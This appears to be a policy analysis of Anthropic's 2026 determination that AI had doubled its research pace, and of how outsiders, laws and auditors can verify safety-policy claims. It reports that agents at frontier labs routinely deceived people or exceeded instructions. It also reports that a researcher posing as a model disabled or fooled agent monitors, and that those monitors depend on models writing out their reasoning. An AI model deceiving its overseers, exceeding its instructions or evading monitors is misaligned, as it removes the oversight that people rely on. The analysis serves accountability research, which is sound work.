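The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it doesn't show whether the pace has doubled. If we loosely treat the interval as a probability distribution, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is between 40% and 50%, depending on the shape we assume. Whether the threshold counts as met therefore depends on how the developer treats uncertainty.

| Possible rule | Verdict on 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
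|---|---|
| Act if the best estimate is at least 2 | Not met |
| Act unless the data rule out 2 | Met |
| Act only once the data rule out everything below 2 | Not met |

Anthropic's policy requires only that the company "determine" whether the pace has doubled, and does not specify which of these rules to use. Anthropic followed something like the second rule with Claude Opus 4, and that would have been reasonable here too. Most of what it plans to do at this threshold, such as keeping better records and testing its models' alignment, would be worth doing even if the true figure were 1.7.

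More data would narrow the interval only slowly. To distinguish 1.9 from 2, METR would need to shrink the lower side of its interval to at most a quarter of its current width and the upper side to at most a ninth. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so even the fourfold improvement would require about 16 times as many models from the same period. Anthropic could wait for the trend to become clear, but it would keep building more capable models in the meantime.

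Waiting is particularly risky because benchmark scores reflect research the company has already done. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month, and individual models typically score three points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, the new trend is only three points above the old one after three months, so a model exactly on the new trend looks like an ordinary good result. By the time a few more models have confirmed the change, the company may have been developing AI at the faster rate for half a year.

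### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it prepared to sell shares. It changed its account twice in the 15 days after it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale. Zinner compared the three versions. The table shows them beside the system card published a day before the third.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
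| 26 October | Original prospectus | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had already failed to identify one in time, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

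In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged a risk it had previously treated as hypothetical. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic stressed in the same amendment that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic removed that sentence. It also made clear that its new conclusion was not based on its observations of current models.

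The system card and the final prospectus can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Anthropic wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. That claim is about one model, whereas a rate of progress describes a series of models. Mythos 5.2 could be unremarkable even though Anthropic expects the next models in the series to arrive twice as fast.

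The words "observe or expect" in the policy make this possible. If Anthropic had observed a rate of 1.9 and expected it to pass 2 with the next few models, it could correctly conclude that it had met the threshold even though no current evidence showed a doubling. These figures are hypothetical, because Anthropic did not publish the estimate behind its determination.

Still, the card's wording could easily mislead. Someone who read on 9 November that Anthropic's newest model did not meet the threshold might reasonably have assumed that the company had not met it either. The policy also uses the same threshold to define a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic meets the threshold because of its overall pace, it is unclear which of its models, if any, becomes highly capable.

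Anthropic had little to gain from releasing Mythos 5.2 a day before the announcement. Its policy would have allowed the release anyway, because crossing this threshold does not by itself require the company to withhold a model.

### Acting on a forecast

By counting expected progress, Anthropic can prepare for a faster pace before it arrives. This makes sense for a company that admits it noticed an acceleration only after the fact. If only observed progress had counted, Anthropic would have concluded in November that it couldn't tell whether the threshold had been met, or that it had not been met yet, while already training models it expected to change the result.

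But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check a measurement. METR could examine the evidence that progress had already sped up, and it disagreed with Anthropic about how to describe it. The November determination rests on unpublished predictions. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Without a number and a date, outsiders can't later tell whether the forecast was right.

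Acting on a forecast can also prevent it from coming true. If Anthropic slows down because it expects progress to double, the doubling may not happen. Critics could then call the warning a false alarm, even if progress would have doubled without the slowdown.

Investors are also an audience for the determination. A company that leaves a known risk out of a prospectus can be sued, so it has a reason to disclose the risk early. Some investors may find much faster progress attractive. Neither motive makes the forecast wrong, but the announcement is less clearly against Anthropic's interests than admitting before a launch that a model is dangerous would be.

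### After the determination

Anthropic's policy contains plans for this threshold, and the company had begun work on several of them before the determination. The determination did not trigger a new list of mandatory safeguards. Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications".

One plan is to improve the search for jailbreaks. Anthropic declared the matching goal in its Roadmap complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bug bounties it ran from April to September. However, the comparison involved only its biological-weapons classifiers, while the plan in the policy concerns its deployment safeguards in general, so meeting the Roadmap goal may not be enough to carry out the whole plan.

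Another plan is an "eyes on everything" system, which would keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems. Anthropic already had part of this in August. Business Today reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that a monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. The monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people.

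These figures show that Anthropic was monitoring its agents on a large scale, but not how many problems the monitors missed. They also cover only the busiest platform, while the plan covers all critical development. The gap could matter more as AI does more of the work. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it "may lose visibility" over some processes, to the point where people might struggle to understand and control them.

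Anthropic also told investors that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that when Amodei announced the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait on 30 November, he wrote that AI could not yet build its successor without people but might soon be able to. That is consistent with Anthropic having met the threshold because of the pace of research it expected, not because AI had replaced its researchers.

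In a 5 November statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy and what new safety and security measures it was taking. The company does not appear to have published this analysis by early December. The main public account of why it considered the threshold met was still a paragraph in its prospectus.

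## Who can check, and what the law adds

An outsider checking Anthropic's announcement about automated research has to find out whether the company measured its progress soundly, whether it has since done what it promised, and whether its conclusion follows from the evidence. The same questions arise for any scaling policy, and answering each one takes a different kind of access.

| What the outsider checks | Example | Access needed |
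|---|---|---|
| The measurement is sound | Benchmark scores show that progress has sped up | The tasks, scoring rules and raw results, and ideally the model itself |
| The company took a promised action | A filter ran on every conversation it was meant to cover | Logs, system settings and private conversations with staff |
| The conclusion follows from the evidence | The risk of catastrophe is low | The whole argument, and any evidence left out of the public version |

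Anyone with an account can repeat some tests on a public model. But they can't switch off its filters to see what it can do without them, or test a model that only staff use. A missing safeguard can be harder to spot, because most conversations look the same with or without a filter. Checking the company's reasoning takes less access to its systems, but the reviewer needs to see all the evidence, since one unfavourable result could change the conclusion.

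### Checks inside the company

Anthropic's own staff have much of this access. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with everyone who has regular clearance. The company also regularly reviews how well it is carrying out the policy. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports, including any that an investigation did not substantiate.

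Having 200 informed readers makes it harder for a false claim to survive in a report. But these readers work for the company, and if they disagree with its conclusion, they generally can't publish the confidential evidence. They can also all miss the same problem, and a channel for reporting breaches is useful only after somebody has spotted one. The classifier gap described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lasted eleven months without the company noticing.

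The roughly annual compliance review includes an outside reviewer, who checks only procedure. Anthropic has detailed conflict-of-interest rules for the people who review its Risk Reports, but the policy does not apply them to the compliance reviewer. Anthropic also does not promise to publish that reviewer's findings.

### Outside reviews of a company's own report

A reviewer can learn more by reading the company's risk assessment in full and publishing a criticism of it. Anthropic calls this practice an experiment and is working towards using it regularly. Its policy requires such a review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the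 Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that judgement. The Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, but the results might stay private.

Anthropic's November determination may require an external review for the first time. The company's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. But because the determination was about the company's overall pace, Anthropic could argue that none of its models is "highly capable" and that this rule therefore doesn't require an external review.

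Under the policy, Anthropic can withhold material from the reviewer only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and not merely because the material is sensitive. The reviewer comments publicly on whether the evidence is adequate, how good the reasoning is and whether the public redactions were reasonable. Anthropic does not restrict what the reviewer can publish, except for confidential information.

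Anthropic's executives approve the report and send it to the board and the Trust. An outside reviewer receives it within a week of that and has 30 days to comment, so a critical review can arrive after the executives have made the decision it criticizes. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, but it has not promised this.

METR has done several such reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that the same assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope. A reviewer of such a claim has to judge the scope as well as the evidence, because the conclusion covers models that do not exist yet.

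In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the revision, and it published an appendix explaining how its two reviews differed. Without such a record, a company could correct its argument after criticism, and readers would not know the original was weaker.

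Two months later, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to assess, but according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied substantially on private evidence, including internal research evaluations and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

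Anthropic's rule has a weakness because it defines a significantly redacted report by what the redactions omit. If Anthropic never puts the evidence in the report, it has nothing to redact, but the public learns no more than if the evidence had been redacted. A better rule would apply whenever the report lacks the evidence readers need to assess its conclusion, for whatever reason.

### The Frontier Risk Report

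A company that writes its own report chooses the subject and much of the evidence. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead wrote its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models, read the models' written reasoning, and received private information about how the companies used the models.

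METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It looked at the agents' abilities, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. The report adds that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

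METR based this conclusion on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (such as hacking METR's own infrastructure), and incidents the companies had reported privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

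The most direct check of a safeguard took place at Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a METR researcher worked inside the company for three weeks and tried to get past the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thinks current models would have great difficulty getting past the monitors.

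An outsider could not have learned this from a list of safeguards. Anthropic could truthfully have reported that it had monitors, but they worked mainly because models have to write down their plans, and that depends on how each company builds and trains its models. METR used information about the models' architecture to conclude that they could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them out. It relied on the companies' statements for the claim that they had not deliberately trained this reasoning to look legible, so even an assessment with unusual access can rest partly on trust.

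The companies also had some control over publication. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence. But METR stated that no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

METR argues that assessing a company periodically is a much more promising way to study misalignment than assessing one model at its public release. Periodic assessment also suits successor models better, because it covers whatever models the company is using at the time, including those it never sells. Its findings still go out of date, and METR warned that larger and more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

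### The terms of the November assessment

METR studied a single company in more depth when it assessed research acceleration at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, which Anthropic redacted for publication.

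Much of what METR saw bears directly on whether a measurement is sound. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of the data:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and grading rubrics;
- historical records of training efficiency and computing power;
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to progress;
- surveys of how much staff thought AI was helping them;
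- code output and spending on AI agents over time;
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

METR's access was limited. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It could study a model's scores but could not run any test it wanted on the model.

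METR worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it believed to be the company's most knowledgeable on measuring acceleration. The researchers collected data, did some of the analysis and gave METR feedback. Outsiders would struggle to interpret the data without help from insiders. But this help also makes the review less independent, because the people whose work is under review influence which data the reviewer sees and how it interprets them.

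Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR used that right, reporting that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some examples from the assessment show the difference:

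| What METR could tell the public | What the public did not get |
|---|---|
| Its overall estimate of the pace of progress | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| That it saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months | The analysis of the various bottlenecks |
| A summary of the data it received | The detailed description of those data |

METR found that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the sensitive information they covered. Its right to disclose a redaction is therefore less useful when the subject itself is secret.

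### Why Anthropic redacted the evidence

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish wrote that describing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

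METR writes, in a text that uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public cannot readily assess the hidden evidence, reconcile it with other sources or reach its own conclusions. People have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important. The problem is worse because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together, so a second team might have read the same data differently.

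McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable. If the danger is that AI research speeds up everywhere, publishing a method for speeding it up could cause the harm the assessment was meant to warn about. But the argument only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors. Anthropic could still give the full report to a second reviewer or a government agency under a duty of confidentiality. thezvi goes further and recommends that Congress subpoena it.

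The commercial reason also makes the safety reason harder to assess, because both support the same redactions. The four-company report needed few important redactions, but when METR asked what was making Anthropic's research faster, it was asking about the company's main advantage over its competitors. This will probably happen again, since the evidence most relevant to automated research is also what a developer most wants to keep secret.

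The private access was still useful. METR learned from the private August report that Anthropic had been less certain than its public statement suggested, which nobody outside the company would otherwise have known. METR could also publish its partial disagreement about whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies permanently. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI pledged to match it. McCandlish says the November assessment was separate from that pledge and began well before it.

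Anthropic had carried out part of its pledge by 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

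These terms give METR more freedom to publish than it had in the November assessment. Anthropic could then redact anything non-public, but now it can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's own risks, incidents or practices.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access.

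| Tier | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may dispute |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the lowest tier and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review. For now, SecureBio would need Anthropic's permission to tell anyone if it reached an unwelcome conclusion about biological risk. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with others.

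It is less clear how much of the models' architecture the METR team can see. CNA reports that architecture is off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead lists certain architectural details among what Anthropic can redact from publications. The difference matters because METR's confidence in monitoring earlier in the year depended partly on knowing that the architecture forced the models to write out long reasoning. If the embedded team cannot check whether that is still true of a successor, it will have to take Anthropic's word.

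OpenAI was further behind. It had promised a similar approach in mid-October, but UA.News describes no comparable team there. According to CNA, Reuters had reported that week that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the negotiations went on. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access.

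Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently at the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but a bank inspector's authority comes from the law, and a bank that dislikes the findings can't end the inspection. Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. An embedded evaluator can watch the company's systems over time, so it is well placed to check whether the company took a promised action, but it can stay only as long as the company allows.

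### Who pays and who chooses

Financial auditors are usually paid by the companies they audit, a conflict of interest that METR tries to avoid. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for risk assessment, although companies have given it access and tokens (credits for using their models). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations. In the November assessment, METR used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data.

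AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI developers, has a similar policy. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind. It took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested pooled industry funding as one way to pay for audits on a larger scale. No company would then pay its own auditor directly, but the industry would still fund the audits.

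Reviewers who refuse the companies' money can still have an incentive to be gentle, because an organization known for its access to unreleased models needs the companies to keep granting it. Anthropic recognizes this problem, and its policy rules out reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on it and similar companies. It also bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer and needs the Trust's approval.

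So far, Anthropic does not seem to have restricted METR's access because of its criticism. In May, METR published a finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported a central conclusion. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data in August and brought six METR staff into the company in October. That is encouraging evidence about one company and one reviewer. But outsiders can't see what a reviewer chose not to write, or which stricter organizations the company did not invite.

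Capacity may be as serious a problem as independence. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people assessed a company that was producing a new internal model every month or two. METR also did much of the independent work across the industry, so if it has a blind spot, that probably affects several companies' reviews.

Better technology could widen access without exposing as many secrets. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that new rules require secure and private audits but offer little guidance on how to achieve them. She favours a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that lets an auditor run agreed tests without taking away the underlying data. This would work well for repeating a measurement, but would be less useful for discovering a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

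### California and New York

All the access described so far depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. UA.News reports that they agreed to independent evaluations, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Statutes can impose penalties and require disclosure, though most leave the company to write its own policy.

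California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example of a law that holds developers to their own safety policies. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment and risks from internal use. The company decides where to set the thresholds and which safeguards to use.

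The company can also rewrite the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It could lawfully replace a promise to pause with a promise to publish reports, as long as it explained the change and then published the reports. Breaking a rule before changing it would be a violation.

The framework a company is legally required to follow may also be separate from its scaling policy. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its RSP that it addresses requirements such as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk through separate compliance frameworks. If a promise appears in the RSP but not in the compliance framework, Anthropic could probably break it without violating the duty to follow a framework. Readers can check the compliance framework to see which promises are legally binding.

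SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, whether or not they appear in the framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. In August, for example, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but in a private report quoted by Brinsa, it called it plausible that the true pace was more than double. A prosecutor would have to show that the public statement was materially misleading about catastrophic risk. Anthropic could reply that its best estimate was below double. The exemption would probably protect it, so misleading emphasis is much harder to punish than an invented test result.

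Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered by the main duties, and the publicity might hurt the company more than the fine.

Several smaller provisions help people find violations. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version, so it cannot rely on the report for the previous model. Large developers must also describe in that report how far outside evaluators took part, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. A company that redacts a published document must keep the original for five years, so an investigator can later compare the two. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers or violations,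 who are often the most likely to know that a promised safeguard was never switched on.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule governed conduct, so a company could not have escaped it by rewriting its own policy. The amended version drops the rule and is much closer to California's model, which requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. The Act also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

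### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits starting in 2028. Mandatory audits address a gap in Anthropic's own rule, which requires outside review only for highly capable models and significantly redacted reports. They do not by themselves determine what a policy contains. If an auditor only compares a company's conduct with its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass easily. An auditor who also judged whether the safeguards were adequate would need access closer to METR's and would have to decide what "adequate" meant.

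Either kind of audit would help outsiders determine whether the company did what it promised, which is the hardest question for them to answer. The first results would come too late for the models discussed here, because several generations of successors will have appeared before 2028 at the pace Anthropic reported in 2026.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act specifies more of what companies must do, and a company cannot remove these duties by amending its scaling policy. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

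But words such as "adequate" still need interpreting. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance, gives more detail. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories have to consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. On cyberattacks, the Code requires more than Anthropic's voluntary RSP, which has no threshold for them.

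Under the Code, a signatory proceeds with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. This resembles the unconditional rule that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Signatories still define their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must justify them and give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on the model. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator.

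The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so a company can show it sensitive evidence without revealing that evidence to competitors.

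These powers may not reach the models that matter most for automated research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Anthropic used Model 2 heavily inside the company and had no plans to release it. The company could argue that such a model falls outside the Act, whereas California at least requires a summary of the risks from internal use.

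### Statements to investors

Anthropic's prospectus is subject to older and stricter rules about accuracy. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep the statement from being misleading. They generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't use that defence.

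A company is liable for the text of its registration statement as it stands when it takes effect, so it has a strong reason to correct the draft before then. Anthropic amended its account of the automated-research threshold twice in the weeks before its shares began trading on 19 November. It may have done so only because its view had changed. But its scaling policy would have let it wait for the next Risk Report, whereas an investor who bought shares in the meantime could have complained that the prospectus was out of date.

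Forecasts and opinions are harder to challenge. Anthropic based its determination partly on what it expected from future models, and a forecast is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can still mislead investors if the speaker does not sincerely hold it, or omits important facts about the basis for it. An investor would have to find out what Anthropic knew when it made the forecast. A court could order the company to hand over internal documents, including evidence which METR was not allowed to publish.

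Congress has given companies extra protection for many forward-looking statements, but not for those in an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had less protection for the forecasts in its prospectus than it will have for similar ones in later reports to shareholders. Investors who sue over later statements under the main anti-fraud rule must also prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

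Securities law does not require Anthropic to have a scaling policy or any particular safeguard. It can require the company to describe its current policy accurately, but the company can still change that policy and disclose the change. Investors can recover money only for losses on their shares. A person who was harmed by a model but never owned shares would have to rely on other law.

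## Conditions that would make a policy checkable

California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, and Illinois will require independent audits. Both the fines and the audits depend on how the company worded its promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what would violate the California law.

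A clause is easy to check if two people who disagree about the dangers of AI would still agree, given the same evidence, on whether the developer had kept it. Eight conditions would bring most clauses closer to this:

1. The clause defines which models it covers, including successors and models that only staff use.
2. A named method determines when the clause applies, and the developer states how uncertain the result is.
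3. The clause has a rule for results that could be on either side of the cut-off.
4. The required safeguard has a test of its own.
5. Each step has a deadline.
6. The developer records its methods and reasoning at the time.
7. An outside reviewer has enough access to check the result.
8. A developer that changes a threshold while assessing a model also reports the result under the old wording.

### Why each condition matters

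A developer shouldn't have to decide that a successor is "significantly" more capable before a rule applies, because the assessment is supposed to determine that. A simpler rule would cover every model that anyone uses for more than testing. This would include a distilled copy or an old model with new tools, but not the experimental models that a company trains, tests and discards.

A numerical threshold is open to dispute if the policy doesn't say how to measure it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is double the baseline pace, but the company did not name an index for measuring that pace. In early November 2026, Anthropic thought it might soon meet the threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applied the same definition and concluded that Anthropic already had.

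Even a good method will sometimes give an interval that includes the cut-off, as the interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 did. The developer can choose a rule for such cases more fairly before it knows which model the rule will delay. An unclear result should count as reaching the threshold if the safeguard is a filter that already exists, but a milder intermediate step may be more realistic if the safeguard would take years to build. Commenting on the automated-research threshold, Anthropic similarly writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections.

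Safeguards need their own tests because a developer can be wrong about how well a safeguard works or where it is switched on, as in Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap. A useful test would check whether a classifier covers all the traffic it is meant to cover and whether it withstands attack.

Outsiders can't tell when a promise is late if it has no deadline. For example, in a Roadmap goal it has since retired, Anthropic planned to audit certain internal models "within a reasonable period of time" after deployment. The Responsible Scaling Officer could allow temporary use before the audit was complete, and usually would.

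A record made at the time prevents a developer from choosing its standard after seeing the result, but it can also help a company defend itself. Anthropic's changelog for March 2025 records its decision to drop a commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. If critics argue that Anthropic missed its 2023 deadline for defining ASL-4, the company can point out that it openly withdrew at least that part of the promise two months before it released Claude Opus 4.

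An outside reviewer is useful even when the developer is candid, because people tend to grade their own work generously. One Roadmap project was to prototype Anthropic's key systems under extreme security, including physical controls. The company later reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal, but had prioritized other work over the physical controls. A reviewer might have accepted that assessment or called the goal half finished.

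The rule about old wording addresses threshold changes made at a convenient moment. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. The draft was not binding, and xAI may have had good reasons for the change, but someone reading only the final version would not know that a model had already exceeded the draft thresholds.

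Under this rule, a developer could still correct a bad threshold, because it would only have to publish a second verdict. Anthropic's August Risk Report already has a section on each threshold that had changed, and the second verdict could go there. The rule should apply from the start of a model's training, since developers may already be able to tell from early results which thresholds the model will reach. The rule would also expose wording that has become inconsistent between documents. In October 2026, Anthropic's Roadmap still described the novel-weapons threshold in roughly the February terms, nearly five months after the policy had replaced them.

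### Three clauses from Anthropic

The table applies the conditions to a public goal, a commitment and a capability threshold.

| Condition | Red-teaming goal | "Maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections | Doubled pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined class of models | Partly: covers the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, with no retest for later ones | Partly: covers "relevant models" | Partly: covers the company's overall pace, so it is unclear which models count |
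| Named method and uncertainty | Partly: a comparison with the bug bounty, with no stated uncertainty | No | No: a number, but no index or interval |
| Rule for unclear results | Partly: a tie is enough, but the overall verdict is a judgement | No | No |
| Test of the safeguard | Yes: the goal is to build one | Partly: a minimum standard for classifiers, with no fixed test | Partly: only for the search for jailbreaks |
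| Deadline | Yes: 1 January 2027 | Applies continuously, with no date for checking | None for making the determination |
| Record made at the time | Partly: dated wording and a summary of the result | Partly: changes appear in later Risk Reports | Partly: dated wording, but an unpublished forecast |
| Reviewer with access | No: Anthropic judged the result | Only if a Risk Report gets an external review | METR studied the pace, but the clause did not require it |
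| Result under old wording | Not needed: the goal did not change | No rule | No rule, despite two rewordings |

The red-teaming goal best meets these conditions. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, in this case by looking for jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of former Roadmap targets, the company set the goal on 19 February. It planned to judge success in a report comparing its internal method with the collective results of its bug bounty.

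Anthropic tested its automated system on 24 pairs, each combining one of eight questions from the bounties with one of three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

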